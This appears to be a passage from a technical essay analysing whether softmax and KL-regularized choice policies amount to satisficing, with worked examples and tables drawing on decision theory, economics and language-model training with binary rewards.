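The constraint in Jeon and colleagues' model is an equality, which gives odd results for people with low standards. Someone who would be content with a mean of 1 on the five actions has an ε of 3 and therefore a β of −0.57. In the model, this person takes the worst action 46% of the time, even though choosing at random would give a mean of 2, which Simon's satisficer would happily accept. Jeon and colleagues label the extreme of negative β anti-rational, but their equivalence covers the whole range of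 β.

Russo and Van Roy avoid the problem by requiring an average shortfall of at most D. With an inequality, an agent that needs a mean of at least 1 chooses at random. But β then does not always identify the aspiration level. On the five actions, any level from 0 to 2 gives β = 0, so someone who knows only that β is zero cannot tell whether the agent would accept a mean of 0 or insist on 2.

Both lines of work also measure the level from the best available option, as an epsilon-optimal agent does. Suppose a sixth action worth 10 becomes available. With ε = 1, the required mean rises from 3 to 9, and the resulting softmax chooses the new action about 86% of the time. If the agent instead requires a mean of at least 3, choosing uniformly among the six actions is now enough, since it gives a mean of 3.33. β therefore falls to zero, and the agent chooses the new action with probability one in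 six.

Neither difference defeats the defence. If we replace the equality with "at least" and the distance from the best with an absolute level τ, the solution is still an exponential tilt or π0 itself. But if we test each choice instead of the average, the solution becomes the hard satisficer.

### What changes when the rewards shift or stretch

Even with those repairs, β is a different kind of quantity from an aspiration level. Adding a constant c to every reward leaves a softmax policy unchanged, because its odds depend only on the differences between rewards. But if c is less than τ minus the highest reward, a satisficer with a fixed τ no longer has any acceptable action. Subtracting 2 from each of the five rewards, for instance, leaves no action worth more than 2, so a satisficer with τ = 3 searches forever.

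The scale of the rewards affects the softmax only through the product β r(a), so multiplying every reward by a positive number k and dividing β by k leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If the house seller starts counting in cents, the aspiration level of $15,000 becomes 1,500,000, a hundred times larger, but β must become a hundred times smaller to keep the same choice probabilities.

An aspiration level is an amount of reward, while β is a rate, measured in nats per unit of reward. The identity for KL divergence gives the tilt itself, with mean reward m, a divergence of βm − ln Z. The derivative of ln Z with respect to β is m, so a small increase in β raises the divergence by β times the increase in m. β is therefore the number of extra nats of divergence that the agent accepts for one more unit of mean reward at the point where it stops. Arumugam and Van Roy likewise interpret their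 β as the slope of the curve that relates information to shortfall.

### Three ways to set β

A designer can fix the penalty, the divergence or the reward. Fixing the penalty means choosing β directly, as in the KL-regularized objective. Braun and Ortega describe 1/β as the price of information.

With a fixed KL budget, the designer sets the largest divergence K the policy may have, and the agent maximizes reward within that limit. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016) use this in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* to model an agent that can deliberate only a limited amount before it must act. They then rewrite the budget as a penalty, with β as the multiplier that enforces the limit.

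In the repaired version of Jeon and colleagues' model, the designer fixes a target τ for the mean reward, and the agent departs from π0 only as far as it must to reach τ.

In a single known problem the three methods can produce the same policy. On the five actions, a β of 0.57, a budget of 0.38 bits and a target of 3 all give the softmax policy with a mean of 3. They separate once the rewards change and the designer leaves the setting alone. The table shows how often each agent then takes the best action:

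| Change to all five rewards | Penalty with β = 0.57 | Budget of 0.38 bits | Mean of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Add 1 | 46% | 46% | 20% |
| Subtract 2 | 46% | 46% | No policy succeeds |
| Double | 68% | 46% | 20% |
| Halve | 33% | 46% | No policy succeeds |

Only the agent with the reward target has an aspiration level. When rewards improve enough for random choice to meet the target, it goes back to choosing at random. When rewards fall so low that even the best action misses the target, it cannot succeed. The agent with a divergence budget uses all of it to get more reward, unless it can take the best action every time with less. When rewards double, the agent with a fixed penalty favors high-reward actions more strongly, because each bit of divergence now gains more reward.

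This limits what we can conclude from rewriting one problem as another. Grau-Moya and colleagues' budget corresponds to a β, but that β changes when the rewards change. For a budget of 0.38 bits, doubling the rewards halves β from 0.57 to 0.28. A reward target also corresponds to a β for each set of rewards, but we can't recover the target from that β alone.

The defender could also compute the policy's mean reward from β and the rewards and call it the agent's implicit aspiration. With β = 0.57, this level is 3 for the original rewards, 4 after adding 1 to each, and about 7.1 after doubling them. Simon's aspiration levels also change, so the implicit level could change and still be an aspiration level. But Simon's seller has a level before an offer arrives and uses it to decide whether to accept. The softmax agent doesn't use the implicit level to choose, and an observer can compute it only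 from the policy and the rewards.

In Arumugam and Van Roy's bandit problems, the shortfall that a given β produces depends on what the agent has learned so far. Whether the agent ends up with the best action depends on how much better that action is than the second best. Some values of β did well early but left the agent permanently with a suboptimal action. Arumugam and Van Roy therefore also tried adjusting β as the agent learned. This helped only slightly when the rewards had normally distributed noise, but made finding the best policy markedly easier when each reward was either 0 or 1.

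## Softmax choice as a search that stops

β does not behave like an aspiration level in the softmax formula. But the formula gives only the probabilities of the final choice, and an agent might arrive at those probabilities through a procedure that does contain such a level. Ortega and colleagues describe a search in which the agent draws options at random until one passes a test. Ortega and Braun describe another, in which the agent keeps the best option it has found until its time runs out.

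### Drawing options until one passes

Ortega and colleagues compare the agent's problem to finding the longest straw. With a handful of straws, one can measure them all. With a huge unsorted pile, there is no obvious improvement on pulling out straws until one is long enough. Their agent draws an option a from π0 and accepts it with probability

min(1, exp(β (r(a) − U*)))

where U* is a target that the agent sets in advance. If it rejects the option, it draws again. They call the accepted option satisficing and U* an aspiration level, which they typically set to the highest reward attainable in principle.

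On the five actions, with a uniform reference, β = ln 2 and U* = 4, the agent always accepts the action worth 4. It accepts the action worth 3 half the time, the action worth 2 a quarter of the time, and so on down to one time in sixteen for the action worth 0. The probability that the agent draws action a and accepts it is π0(a) exp(β r(a)) exp(−βU*). The last factor is the same for every action, so the agent chooses in proportion to π0(a) exp(β r(a)), which is the exponential tilt. The agent accepts a draw with probability 31/80, so the search takes 80/31, or about 2.6, draws on average.

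So the agent follows the softmax policy exactly, without looking at every option. The length of the search depends on how π0 distributes probability over the rewards, not on how many options there are. With five million actions, a million at each reward, the search would still take about 2.6 draws.

Ortega and colleagues simulated the search on one million policies. For the rewards, they squared a million evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 and assigned the results to the policies at random. They used a uniform reference and U* = 1, and ran the search 300 times for each β. The number of policies inspected grew roughly in proportion to β, while the mean reward rose by less and less. In calculated averages for this set-up, the agent inspects about 19 policies at β = 10 and gets a reward of 0.89, compared with 0.33 for choosing at random. At β = 100, it inspects about 199 and gets 0.99.

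The choice probabilities match the softmax exactly only if the agent can draw a rejected option again. In the version that Ortega and colleagues describe alongside the simulation, the agent draws without replacement, which makes almost no difference with a million policies. But with five actions, the agent would choose the best one 62% of the time instead of 52%, because every rejection leaves fewer alternatives to it.

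The case for calling this satisficing is that the agent can tell whether an option passes the test by looking at that option alone, whereas identifying the best option would require comparing it with all the others. Ortega and colleagues point out that the agent can therefore inspect many options in parallel and return any that pass. It also stops at an option that passes, much as Simon's satisficer does.

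### What the target does

An aspiration level should affect what an agent settles for. U* doesn't, as long as it is at least as high as the best reward. Raising it by one point halves every acceptance probability in the example, which doubles the length of the search and leaves the choices unchanged. Lowering it below the best reward does change them:

| Target U* | Relative chances of rewards 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Chance of best action | Mean reward | Average number of draws |
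|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 20% | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 : 2 : 2 : 2 : 2 | 22% | 2.22 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1 : 2 : 4 : 4 : 4 | 27% | 2.53 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1 : 2 : 4 : 8 : 8 | 35% | 2.87 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1 : 2 : 4 : 8 : 16 | 52% | 3.16 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1 : 2 : 4 : 8 : 16 | 52% | 3.16 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 1 : 2 : 4 : 8 : 16 | 52% | 3.16 | 165.2 |

A very high target therefore wastes draws. To have a 99% chance of at least one acceptance, the agent needs 10 draws with U* = 4 and 759 with U* = 10. It could follow Simon's advice and lower the target whenever it has trouble finding anything acceptable. Lowering it from 10 to 4 would shorten the search without affecting which actions the agent tends to choose, because the acceptance probabilities stay in the same proportions throughout.

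Once the target falls below the best reward, the formula exp(β(r − U*)) exceeds one for the best options, and the minimum in the acceptance rule caps it. The policy becomes

π(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(β min(r(a), U*))

This policy, the clipped tilt, treats every reward above U* as equal to U*, so it maximizes the KL-regularized objective with min(r, U*) in place of r. With U* = 2, the actions worth 2, 3 and 4 each have a 27% chance, and the agent no longer favours the better of two acceptable actions. Below U* the policy still behaves like a softmax, with a 20% chance of choosing an action worth 0 or 1. Raising β lowers that chance, to about 2% at β = 4 ln 2, and as β goes to infinity the clipped tilt becomes the hard satisficer with τ = 2.

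The acceptance rule can therefore contain a real aspiration level only when it no longer produces the softmax. Ortega and colleagues rule this case out. They prove that the search samples from the tilt, but when β is positive their theorem requires U* to be at least the maximum reward, and they describe a smaller value as "not permitted". This requirement follows from how they define reward. They model deliberation as repeated random attempts to hit a target, and they measure a target's difficulty by the negative logarithm of the chance of hitting it, divided by β. An option's reward is U* minus the difficulty of its target, so the chance of hitting that target is exp(β(r − U*)). Since a chance cannot exceed one, no reward can exceed U*. The search is shortest when U* equals the maximum reward.

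Unlike Simon's house seller, the agent in this theory cannot settle for less than the best possible option, because the rewards determine its target. The requirement also weakens the argument about what the agent has to check. The agent can test one option without looking at the others only if it already knows that no option is worth more than U*, which is a fact about all of them. It may know this without much work, for instance because scores only run from 0 to 1. But if the best available option scores far below 1, the search will be long because the agent doesn't know a tighter bound.

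### A new threshold for every option

There is another place to look for an aspiration level. To accept an option with probability exp(β(r − U*)), a computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and accepts if u is no larger than that probability. Taking logarithms, it accepts if

r ≥ U* + (1/β) ln u

The right-hand side is a threshold that never exceeds U* and lies 1/β below it on average. In the example with U* = 4, the threshold falls between 3 and 4 half the time, between 2 and 3 a quarter of the time, between 1 and 2 an eighth of the time, and so on, with an average of about 2.56. An agent that follows the acceptance rule therefore behaves exactly like one that draws a random threshold for each option and accepts the option if it meets that threshold.

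Raising U* above the best reward only lengthens the search, because the distance between U* and the threshold follows an exponential distribution, which is memoryless. If U* is 10, most thresholds are above 4, so no option passes. But among the thresholds at or below 4, half are between 3 and 4, a quarter are between 2 and 3, and so on, as before.

This gives β a more plausible role in satisficing, since a lower β means laxer thresholds. But the agent draws a new random threshold for each action it considers. It can reject an action worth 3 because the threshold was 3.5, then accept an action worth 1 because the next threshold was 0.5. In the example, about 7% of searches end with an action worse than one the agent has already rejected. Simon's seller may also accept less than an earlier offer, but only after a run of poor offers, whereas the random thresholds vary regardless of what the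 agent has seen.

The obvious repair is to draw one threshold at the start of each decision and keep it until the search ends. The agent is then an ordinary hard satisficer with a random τ. Half the time the threshold is above 3 and only the action worth 4 will do. A quarter of the time the actions worth 3 and 4 both pass, and the agent takes each with probability one half. Adding up the cases, the chance of the best action is

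1/2 + (1/4)(1/2) + (1/8)(1/3) + (1/16)(1/4) + (1/16)(1/5) ≈ 0.69

compared with 0.52 for the softmax. A strict threshold that applies to one option costs the agent one draw, after which a lax one may let a poor option through. A strict threshold that lasts makes the agent keep going until it finds something good, so the search takes about 3.5 draws instead of 2.6.

The resulting policy isn't a softmax at any β. Its odds of 4 over 3 are about 3.6 to 1 and its odds of 1 over 0 are 2.25 to 1, but a softmax with a uniform reference would make them equal. The odds also depend on which other actions are available. If only the actions worth 3 and 4 remain, the odds between them fall to 3 to 1, whereas with a new threshold for each option they stay at 2 to 1. U* now affects whether the search ends as well as how long it takes. With U* = 10, the threshold is above 4 in 63 decisions out of 64, and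 in those decisions the agent never finds an acceptable action.

### Random thresholds in economics

Economists have studied several models that combine satisficing with random choice, most of which keep the threshold fixed throughout a decision. In Kovach and Ülkü's *Satisficing with a variable threshold* (2020), an agent draws one threshold per decision, goes through the options in a set order, and takes the first that meets the threshold. If none does, the agent abstains.

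The agent's choice depends heavily on the order of the list. If the five actions run from best to worst, the agent always takes the best one. Suppose instead that they run from worst to best, and that the thresholds have the distribution given above for U* = 4. The agent takes the worst action that passes, so it chooses the actions worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. These are very close to the softmax probabilities, and a slightly different distribution of thresholds would match them exactly. But if the action worth 3 is removed, all of its probability goes to the action worth 4, and the odds of choosing 4 over 2 rise from 4:1 to 6:1, whereas under softmax they would stay at 4:1.

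The randomness can also come from the order of search. *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) models this with a threshold that never changes. For example, a traveller in an airport bookshop wants a book that is funny, well reviewed and long enough for the flight. They buy the first suitable book they find, which depends on where they start looking. If they find none, they buy the best one they have seen. Choices therefore vary only among acceptable options, and an unacceptable option is never chosen when an acceptable one is available.

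Aguiar and colleagues ask what an observer could learn from choice frequencies alone. They assume that every option has some chance of coming first in the search and that the agent is never indifferent between two options. The data then fit the model if and only if two conditions hold: the agent chooses randomly only among options that it sometimes chooses from every menu containing them, and its choices never reveal a contradictory ranking. A softmax with a finite β gives every option on a menu some chance of being chosen, so its data always fit. The observer can suppose that the agent finds every option good enough and takes the first one it comes across, which is the best of the five actions 16 times out of 31.

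Requiring the same distribution of search orders for every menu does not exclude the softmax either. Aguiar and colleagues show that under this requirement, when every option is sometimes chosen, the model covers exactly the random utility models, in which an agent's rewards vary from one decision to the next and it always chooses the option with the highest reward. The softmax is one of these, and the agent can generate a suitable search order by drawing the first option with the softmax probabilities, the next from the remaining options in the same proportions, and so on.

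Formally, this makes the softmax a form of satisficing, but the classification is not very useful. The aspiration level is so low that it excludes nothing, and the preference for better actions comes entirely from the order of search, which the model does not explain. With a higher aspiration level, the model predicts that some options are never chosen when a better one is acceptable, and the softmax violates this prediction.

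Aguiar and Kimya (2019), in *Adaptive stochastic search*, let the threshold depend on the menu, as U* does when it equals the best available reward. In their model, this can produce choices that random utility models cannot, such as an option becoming more popular when the menu grows. In the search that Ortega and colleagues describe, adding an action worth 10 raises U* to 10 but does not change the odds among the old actions. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) makes a similar distinction for the sets of options that people consider before choosing. The monotonicity condition it studies can fail when thresholds depend on the menu, but it holds when the threshold is random and has the same distribution for every menu.

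*A simple satisficing model* (Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus, 2022) uses the closest economic counterpart of the acceptance rule to estimate thresholds from survey data. People look at options in turn, and each option passes with probability 1 / (1 + exp(τ − v)), where v is the part of its value that the researcher can observe. If no option passes, a backup rule decides. The probability of choosing a later option is the chance that it passes multiplied by the chances that each earlier one fails. The model treats these events as independent, which in effect draws a new threshold for each option.

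Their acceptance curve also links the softmax to the clipped tilt. When τ is far above every v, the acceptance probability is close to exp(v − τ), and drawing options at random until one is accepted would give a softmax. When τ lies among the options, the curve flattens above τ. For the five actions, with v = r ln 2 and τ = 2 ln 2, repeated uniform draws would choose the actions worth 0 to 4 with probabilities of about 8%, 13%, 20%, 27% and 32%. The preference for better actions weakens gradually as reward rises, rather than stopping at a particular reward.

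But Sandorf and colleagues hold that within a decision "there is only one threshold utility", fixed by the person's preferences and aspirations. They use probabilities because a researcher cannot observe the threshold, not because it changes from one option to the next. Their formula is a convenient approximation to an agent with a stable threshold, which an agent that really drew a new threshold for each option would not have.

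### Keeping the best option until time runs out

Ortega and Braun describe a different way a softmax policy could come from searching. Their agent draws options at random and remembers the best one so far. It stops when its resources run out, not when it decides an option is good enough, and takes the best option it has found.

If F(v) is the chance that a single draw is worth v or less, then the chance that the best of m draws is worth v or less is F(v)^m. On the five actions, the best of three draws is worth 4 with probability 1 − (4/5)³, or 49%. The comparison with the softmax at β = ln 2 is close:

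| Search | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean reward | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold for each option (softmax) | 3% | 6% | 13% | 26% | 52% | 3.16 | 2.6 |
| One threshold per decision | 1% | 3% | 7% | 19% | 69% | 3.53 | 3.5 |
| Best of three draws | 1% | 6% | 15% | 30% | 49% | 3.20 | 3.0 |

On the KL-regularized objective, the best of three draws scores 2.60, just below the softmax's maximum of 2.63.

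To explain the resemblance, Ortega and Braun compare the odds. When rewards vary continuously and μ is the density of a single draw, the log odds between two rewards v and w after m draws are

(m − 1) (ln F(v) − ln F(w)) + ln(μ(v) / μ(w))

For an exponential tilt they are β(v − w) plus the same last term. So taking the best of m draws is also a tilt of π0, with m − 1 in place of β and ln F in place of reward. The two policies coincide when ln F increases linearly with reward, as it does if the shortfall from the highest possible reward is exponentially distributed.

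They generally differ, because F depends only on how the options rank. If the best action's reward rises from 4 to 5, the agent that keeps the best of three draws still chooses that action 49% of the time, while the softmax agent's probability of choosing it rises from 52% to 68%. Halving all the rewards also leaves the best-of-three agent's choices unchanged, but it makes the softmax less selective.

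Ortega and Braun then state a theorem that is supposed to hold for any finite set of options. Let M be any distribution that gives every option a positive probability, and let M_β be the distribution of the best of β draws from M, where β is a positive whole number. Then there are positive constants δ and ξ such that, for every option a and every β,

|π_β(a) − M_β(a)| ≤ exp(−(β − ξ) δ)

They conclude that β can be interpreted as the number of samples the agent draws to estimate the maximum.

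The theorem is too weak to support this. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) proves it by bounding the two policies separately. As β grows, the tilt and the best of β draws both give exponentially little probability to anything but the best option, so the gap between them shrinks. The best of 2β draws would satisfy a bound of the same form, so the theorem gives no reason to equate β with one number of draws over another. It also constrains the gap little when β is small. On the five actions, a softmax with β = 3 chooses the best action 95% of the time, and the best of three draws does so 49% of the time. With β = 10 and ten draws, the figures are almost 100% and 89%.

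The constants also cannot depend only on M, contrary to the theorem's statement, because rescaling the rewards changes the softmax but not the best of β draws. In the proof, they also involve the rewards and π0.

There is a better argument for the same idea if the time available is random. Suppose options reach the agent at unpredictable moments, at a steady average rate, until a deadline. The number of draws N then follows a Poisson distribution with some mean λ, and we count only the cases in which at least one option arrives. On the five actions, the chance that all N draws are worth k or less is

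(exp(λ(k + 1)/5) − 1) / (exp(λ) − 1)

With λ = 5 ln 2, or about 3.47, this equals (2^(k+1) − 1)/31. The five actions therefore have probabilities 1/31, 2/31, 4/31, 8/31 and 16/31, the same as the softmax at β = ln 2. The agent draws about 3.6 options on average. The match depends on evenly spaced rewards and a uniform reference, but it shows that an agent trying to find the best option under an unpredictable deadline can have exactly the choice probabilities of a softmax. In economics, *A Model of Stochastic Choice From Lists* (Ishii, Kovach and Ulku, 2020) describes a similar agent, which looks through a list to a random depth and then chooses among the options it has seen.

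### Does an interrupted maximizer satisfice?

Ortega and Braun present the interrupted search as an interpretation of satisficing. They forbid the agent to reason about its own limits, which avoids the regress that a maximizer faces if it accounts for all the resources its deliberation uses. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) explain that such an agent tries to maximize ordinary expected reward but runs out of resources, and so looks to an outside observer as if it had optimized the KL-regularized objective. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016), β measures resources for deliberation that are "neither known to, nor controllable by the decision-maker".

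On this account the agent has no aspiration level. It aims for the best option throughout, and it stops for reasons unrelated to what it has found. If the first of three draws is the action worth 4, a satisficer with τ = 3 stops there, while the interrupted maximizer makes two more draws unless it knows that nothing better exists. If all three draws are poor, the satisficer continues, while the interrupted maximizer takes the best of them. The interrupted maximizer ends up with an action worth 0 or 1 about 6% of the time.

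These differences concern the search, so an observer can't see them from the final choices alone. Aguiar and colleagues describe earlier tests of satisficing that used more data. In one, researchers recorded how people's choices changed as they spent more time thinking. Another used browsing histories to find the order in which people had looked at products.

Ortega and Braun also describe an agent that stops when it judges that further draws are not worth the effort, rather than when it is interrupted. In their example with ten possible values and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best sample size is about 35. If the agent can also see what it has found so far, it does better with a threshold than with a fixed number of draws. Suppose each draw from the five actions carries a penalty of 0.3 points. The best fixed number is three draws, which gives a mean reward of 2.3 after penalties. Stopping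 at the first action worth at least 3 raises this to 2.75, but an agent that does this no longer chooses like a softmax policy.

Whoever sets the deadline can still apply a standard of good enough. Ortega and Braun mention algorithms that keep improving their answer as they run, until a user stops them when the answer is probably good enough. A user who wants a mean reward of at least 3 from the five actions would allow three draws, since two give a mean of only 2.8. This aspiration level determines when the search stops, but it applies to the average result of searches of that length, and the user sets it without seeing what this particular search has found.

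## How the rules treat options better than good enough

The critic also argues that a satisficer does not favour the better of two acceptable options, whereas a softmax policy always does. Simon's house seller is a counterexample to the first claim, and the second claim is strictly true only when the reference policy is uniform.

### What rises with reward

Under a plain softmax, an action with a higher reward always has a higher probability. This property is strict monotonicity. For a KL-regularized policy it holds only for the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability:

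π_β(a) / π0(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Z

Suppose the reference policy takes a familiar action worth 3 with probability 90% and an unusual action worth 4 with probability 10%. At β = ln 2, their weights are 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and 0.1 × 16 = 1.6, so the KL-regularized policy takes the better action only 18% of the time. The better action becomes more likely than the worse one only when exp(β) exceeds 9, which requires a β above about 2.2.

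*SAGE* (2026) treats this dependence on the reference as a defect in language model training. A rare answer that earns a reward gains probability only in proportion to how likely it was at the start, so training does little to reinforce unusual reasoning that works.

If one action's reward rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises under every tilt with β above zero, provided the reference gives it a probability strictly between zero and one. Raising the unusual action's reward from 4 to 5 increases its probability from 18% to 31%. A hard satisficer with τ = 3 still chooses the two actions 90% and 10% of the time, because both were already acceptable.

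The ratio equals one at a reward of (1/β) ln Z. Actions worth more than this gain probability relative to the reference and actions worth less lose it, so this reward is the closest thing in the formula to a line between good and bad options. For the five actions at β = ln 2, the line is at 2.63, so the actions worth 3 and 4 gain probability and the others lose it. But each extra point of reward doubles the ratio both below and above the line, so extra reward has the same effect on either side. The line also depends on which options are available. If an action worth 10 is added, the line rises to 7.46 and all five of the original actions lose probability.

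### The axioms behind the softmax

Pitis argues that under certain conditions an agent ought to be strictly monotone, and that softmax is then the only policy available to it. To argue this, Pitis distinguishes chance, where the environment determines what happens, from choice, where the agent does.

For chance, Pitis adopts the standard axioms of expected utility, under which a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. The agent must also be consistent over time, ranking two plans that begin with the same action by what follows that action. For choice there are two further axioms, and each applies both to the policy and to the value of having a set of options:

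- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their rewards, and the probability of an action depends only on how much value the set would lose without it.
- Monotonicity. A better action has a higher probability, and improving an action never makes the set less valuable.

With at least three actions, an agent meets all these conditions if and only if it follows a Boltzmann policy for some β above zero. A set of options is then worth (1/β) ln Σ exp(β r). For decisions over many steps, r becomes the action's reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

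At β = ln 2, the five actions are together worth log₂ 31, or 4.95, which is 1.79 more than the mean reward. Pitis calls this excess the option premium, the value of being able to choose. Without the best action, the set would be worth log₂ 15, or 3.91, a loss of 1.05. The formula 1 − exp(−β × loss) converts this loss into the best action's softmax probability, 52%. The proof relies heavily on the axiom that ties probabilities to lost value, and Pitis acknowledges that this axiom is a strong assumption.

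Monotonicity of the policy has a narrower role. It excludes uniform random choice, where the odds are always even, and a softmax with a negative β, both of which also make the odds depend only on reward differences. It also excludes the pure maximizer, which gives the actions worth 0 and 1 the same probability, zero, even though one is better. A hard satisficer with τ = 2 violates monotonicity for the same reason, and also because it gives the actions worth 2, 3 and 4 the same probability.

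The theorem cannot show that a rational agent should not satisfice, because its axioms already rule out satisficing. A hard satisficer with τ = 2 is equally likely to take the actions worth 3 and 2 but never takes the action worth 1, although the difference between 3 and 2 is the same as between 2 and 1. Anyone who thinks that some rewards are good enough will deny that only differences matter. The clipped tilt is compatible with a weaker form of independence, in which the odds between two actions do not depend on what else is available. Pitis says that the theorem's normative force depends on how compelling the axioms are.

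The theorem also weakens the critic's case in one respect. If strict monotonicity excludes pure maximization, always favouring the better of two options does not make an agent a maximizer.

Pitis's proof that expected return never falls as β rises compares two policies. For a single choice with a KL penalty, let R₁ and D₁ be the mean reward and divergence of the tilt at some β₁, and let R₂ and D₂ be those at a lower β₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other on its own objective, so

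R₁ − R₂ ≥ (D₁ − D₂) / β₁

R₁ − R₂ ≤ (D₁ − D₂) / β₂

Because 1/β₁ is smaller than 1/β₂, both lines can hold only if D₁ is at least D₂. The first line then implies that R₁ is at least R₂. Pitis uses entropy over a whole sequence of decisions instead of divergence, and notes that the argument works for any convex regularizer.

This doesn't show that the softmax is a maximizer held back by a low β, because a hard satisficer's mean reward also never falls as τ rises, as long as some action remains acceptable. Both facts describe what happens when someone changes the setting, not how a policy with a fixed setting treats options above a standard.

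### Ten paraphrases and one different answer

Independence of irrelevant alternatives fails when some actions are near-copies of one another. Pitis gives the example of a language model with eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. A Boltzmann policy gives each response the same probability, so it produces one of the paraphrases 91% of the time.

Duplicates can also outweigh a better response. Suppose the ten paraphrases are worth 3 each, the distinct response is worth 4, and β = ln 2. The distinct response is twice as likely as any single paraphrase, yet the policy still produces a paraphrase 83% of the time. Strict monotonicity holds for individual strings of words, but not necessarily for groups of strings that a reader would count as the same response.

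A hard satisficer that draws from the same uniform reference has the same problem, because it would produce a paraphrase ten times out of eleven if all eleven responses were acceptable. The problem comes from treating every string as a separate alternative. If the reference policy instead gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of one half, tilting it with equal rewards leaves that probability unchanged.

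As a remedy, Pitis recommends the nested logit, a model from economics that first chooses a group of similar actions and then an action within the group. If the policy responds half as strongly to differences between groups as to differences within them, the paraphrases' share falls from 91% to 76%. The share approaches one half as the response to differences between groups approaches zero.

### Adding an action worth 10

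The rules differ most in how they treat an option that is far better than good enough. Suppose we add a sixth action worth 10 to the five, and the reference policy is uniform over all six. In the table, each rule without a τ starts from the softmax over the original five actions at β = ln 2, whose mean is 3.16, and holds a different quantity fixed when the sixth is added.

| Rule | What stays fixed | Chance of best action before | Chance of new action | New mean reward |
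|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | β = ln 2 | 52% | 97% | 9.80 |
| Maximum minus ε | ε = 0.84 | 52% | 88% | 9.16 |
| KL budget | 0.53 bits | 52% | 53% | 6.45 |
| Hard satisficer | τ = 2 | 33% | 25% | 4.75 |
| Clipped tilt | τ = 2, β = ln 2 | 27% | 21% | 4.11 |
| Target for the mean | At least 3.16 | 52% | 17% | 3.33 |

With a fixed penalty, the new action has a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while the five old actions have a total weight of 31. The old actions therefore make up only 3% of the choices.

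The agent that must stay within 0.84 of the maximum now needs a mean of 9.16, which it can reach only by taking the new action most of the time. Its β falls to 0.48. *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization* (2018) studies an agent that also gives up a fixed amount of expected utility but chooses its policy by minimizing entropy. This produces ε-greedy choice, a standard reinforcement learning rule that usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally picks at random. Fixing the amount of utility given up is therefore not enough to produce the softmax.

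The agent with a KL budget gets as much reward as it can within 0.53 bits, which lowers its β to 0.22. If the new action had a reward of 100, its probability would be 54%, and no larger reward could raise it further, because moving one action from 1/6 to 54% uses the whole budget. With a fixed penalty, the probability would be almost 100%. The budget limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about KL penalties in language-model training.

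The hard satisficer takes each of the four acceptable actions a quarter of the time, so it chooses an action worth 10 no more often than one worth 2. The clipped tilt also counts a reward of 10 as 2, which gives the new action a weight of 4 out of 19, or about 21%. This is lower than the hard satisficer's 25% because the clipped tilt still takes the actions worth 0 and 1 about 16% of the time.

The agent with a target for its mean reward reacts least. It goes back to choosing at random because that now meets the target, so it takes the action worth 0 as often as the action worth 10.

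Four of these six rules produce a softmax, and the probability they assign to the new action ranges from 17% to 97%. How strongly a softmax agent pursues an exceptional option therefore depends on what its designer holds fixed. A low probability doesn't identify a satisficer either. A satisficer that draws two actions at a time and keeps the better one if it is worth at least 2 would choose the new action 34% of the time, and one that draws ten at a time would choose it 84%.

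### When the reward is pass or fail

The hard satisficer and the clipped tilt ignore differences above τ. A softmax policy also ignores them when its reward is like Simon's payoff of 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing it, because the tilt then keeps passing outputs in their reference proportions. For example, if actions worth at least 2 pass, then at β = ln 2 each of the four passing actions has a probability of 20%, including the one worth 10.

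Developers commonly train language models on mathematics and code with binary rewards, because a program can check the answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that expected reward alone does not distinguish between policies that always pass. A policy that repeats one correct answer has the same expected reward, 1, as a policy that spreads its probability over every correct answer. Among these policies, even a small KL penalty favours the one closest to the reference policy, which is the hard satisficer's policy.

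If the reference passes with probability A, the β that gives a pass rate of μ is

β = ln(μ / (1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A) / A)

A pass rate of 90% requires a β of 4.4 when the reference passes 10% of the time, 2.2 when it passes half the time, and zero when it already passes 90% of the time. Dymetman therefore considers μ the more meaningful quantity to specify, though using it requires an estimate of A. Training a policy this way involves two standards, a test for each output and the share of outputs that should pass it.

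Whether a policy with a pass/fail reward satisfices depends on what the test leaves out. If people care only whether a proof is valid, every valid proof is also a best one, and satisficing is indistinguishable from maximizing. If the test only requires a program to finish within a second, some passing programs are better than others, but the tilt does not favour the better ones. A softmax still favours options with higher reward, as the critic claims, but it may not favour the options that people would judge better on a finer scale.

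Training may not preserve this evenness among passing outputs. Dymetman points out that a model can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, but matching the reference's proportions among all the correct ones is hard and sometimes impossible. When none of the available policies matches the tilt, a high β favours the one that passes most often, even if it is far from the reference.

In one small example, there are 27 sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. Dymetman restricted the policy so that the last symbol could depend only on the middle one. This policy could not compare the first and last symbols, but it could pass by repeating one symbol throughout. At β = 5 it gave 97% of its probability to the sequences 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 10 it gave 97% to 000 alone. The reference conditioned on passing would have given about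 49% to the six passing sequences that do not repeat one symbol throughout. Other policies under the same restriction came much closer to that distribution but passed less often. The collapse also occurred at high β without the restriction, when training started from the reference policy, so the policy's inability to represent the right distribution is not the only cause. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses a more direct safeguard, a penalty on changes in the relative probabilities of accepted responses.

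### Softsatisficing

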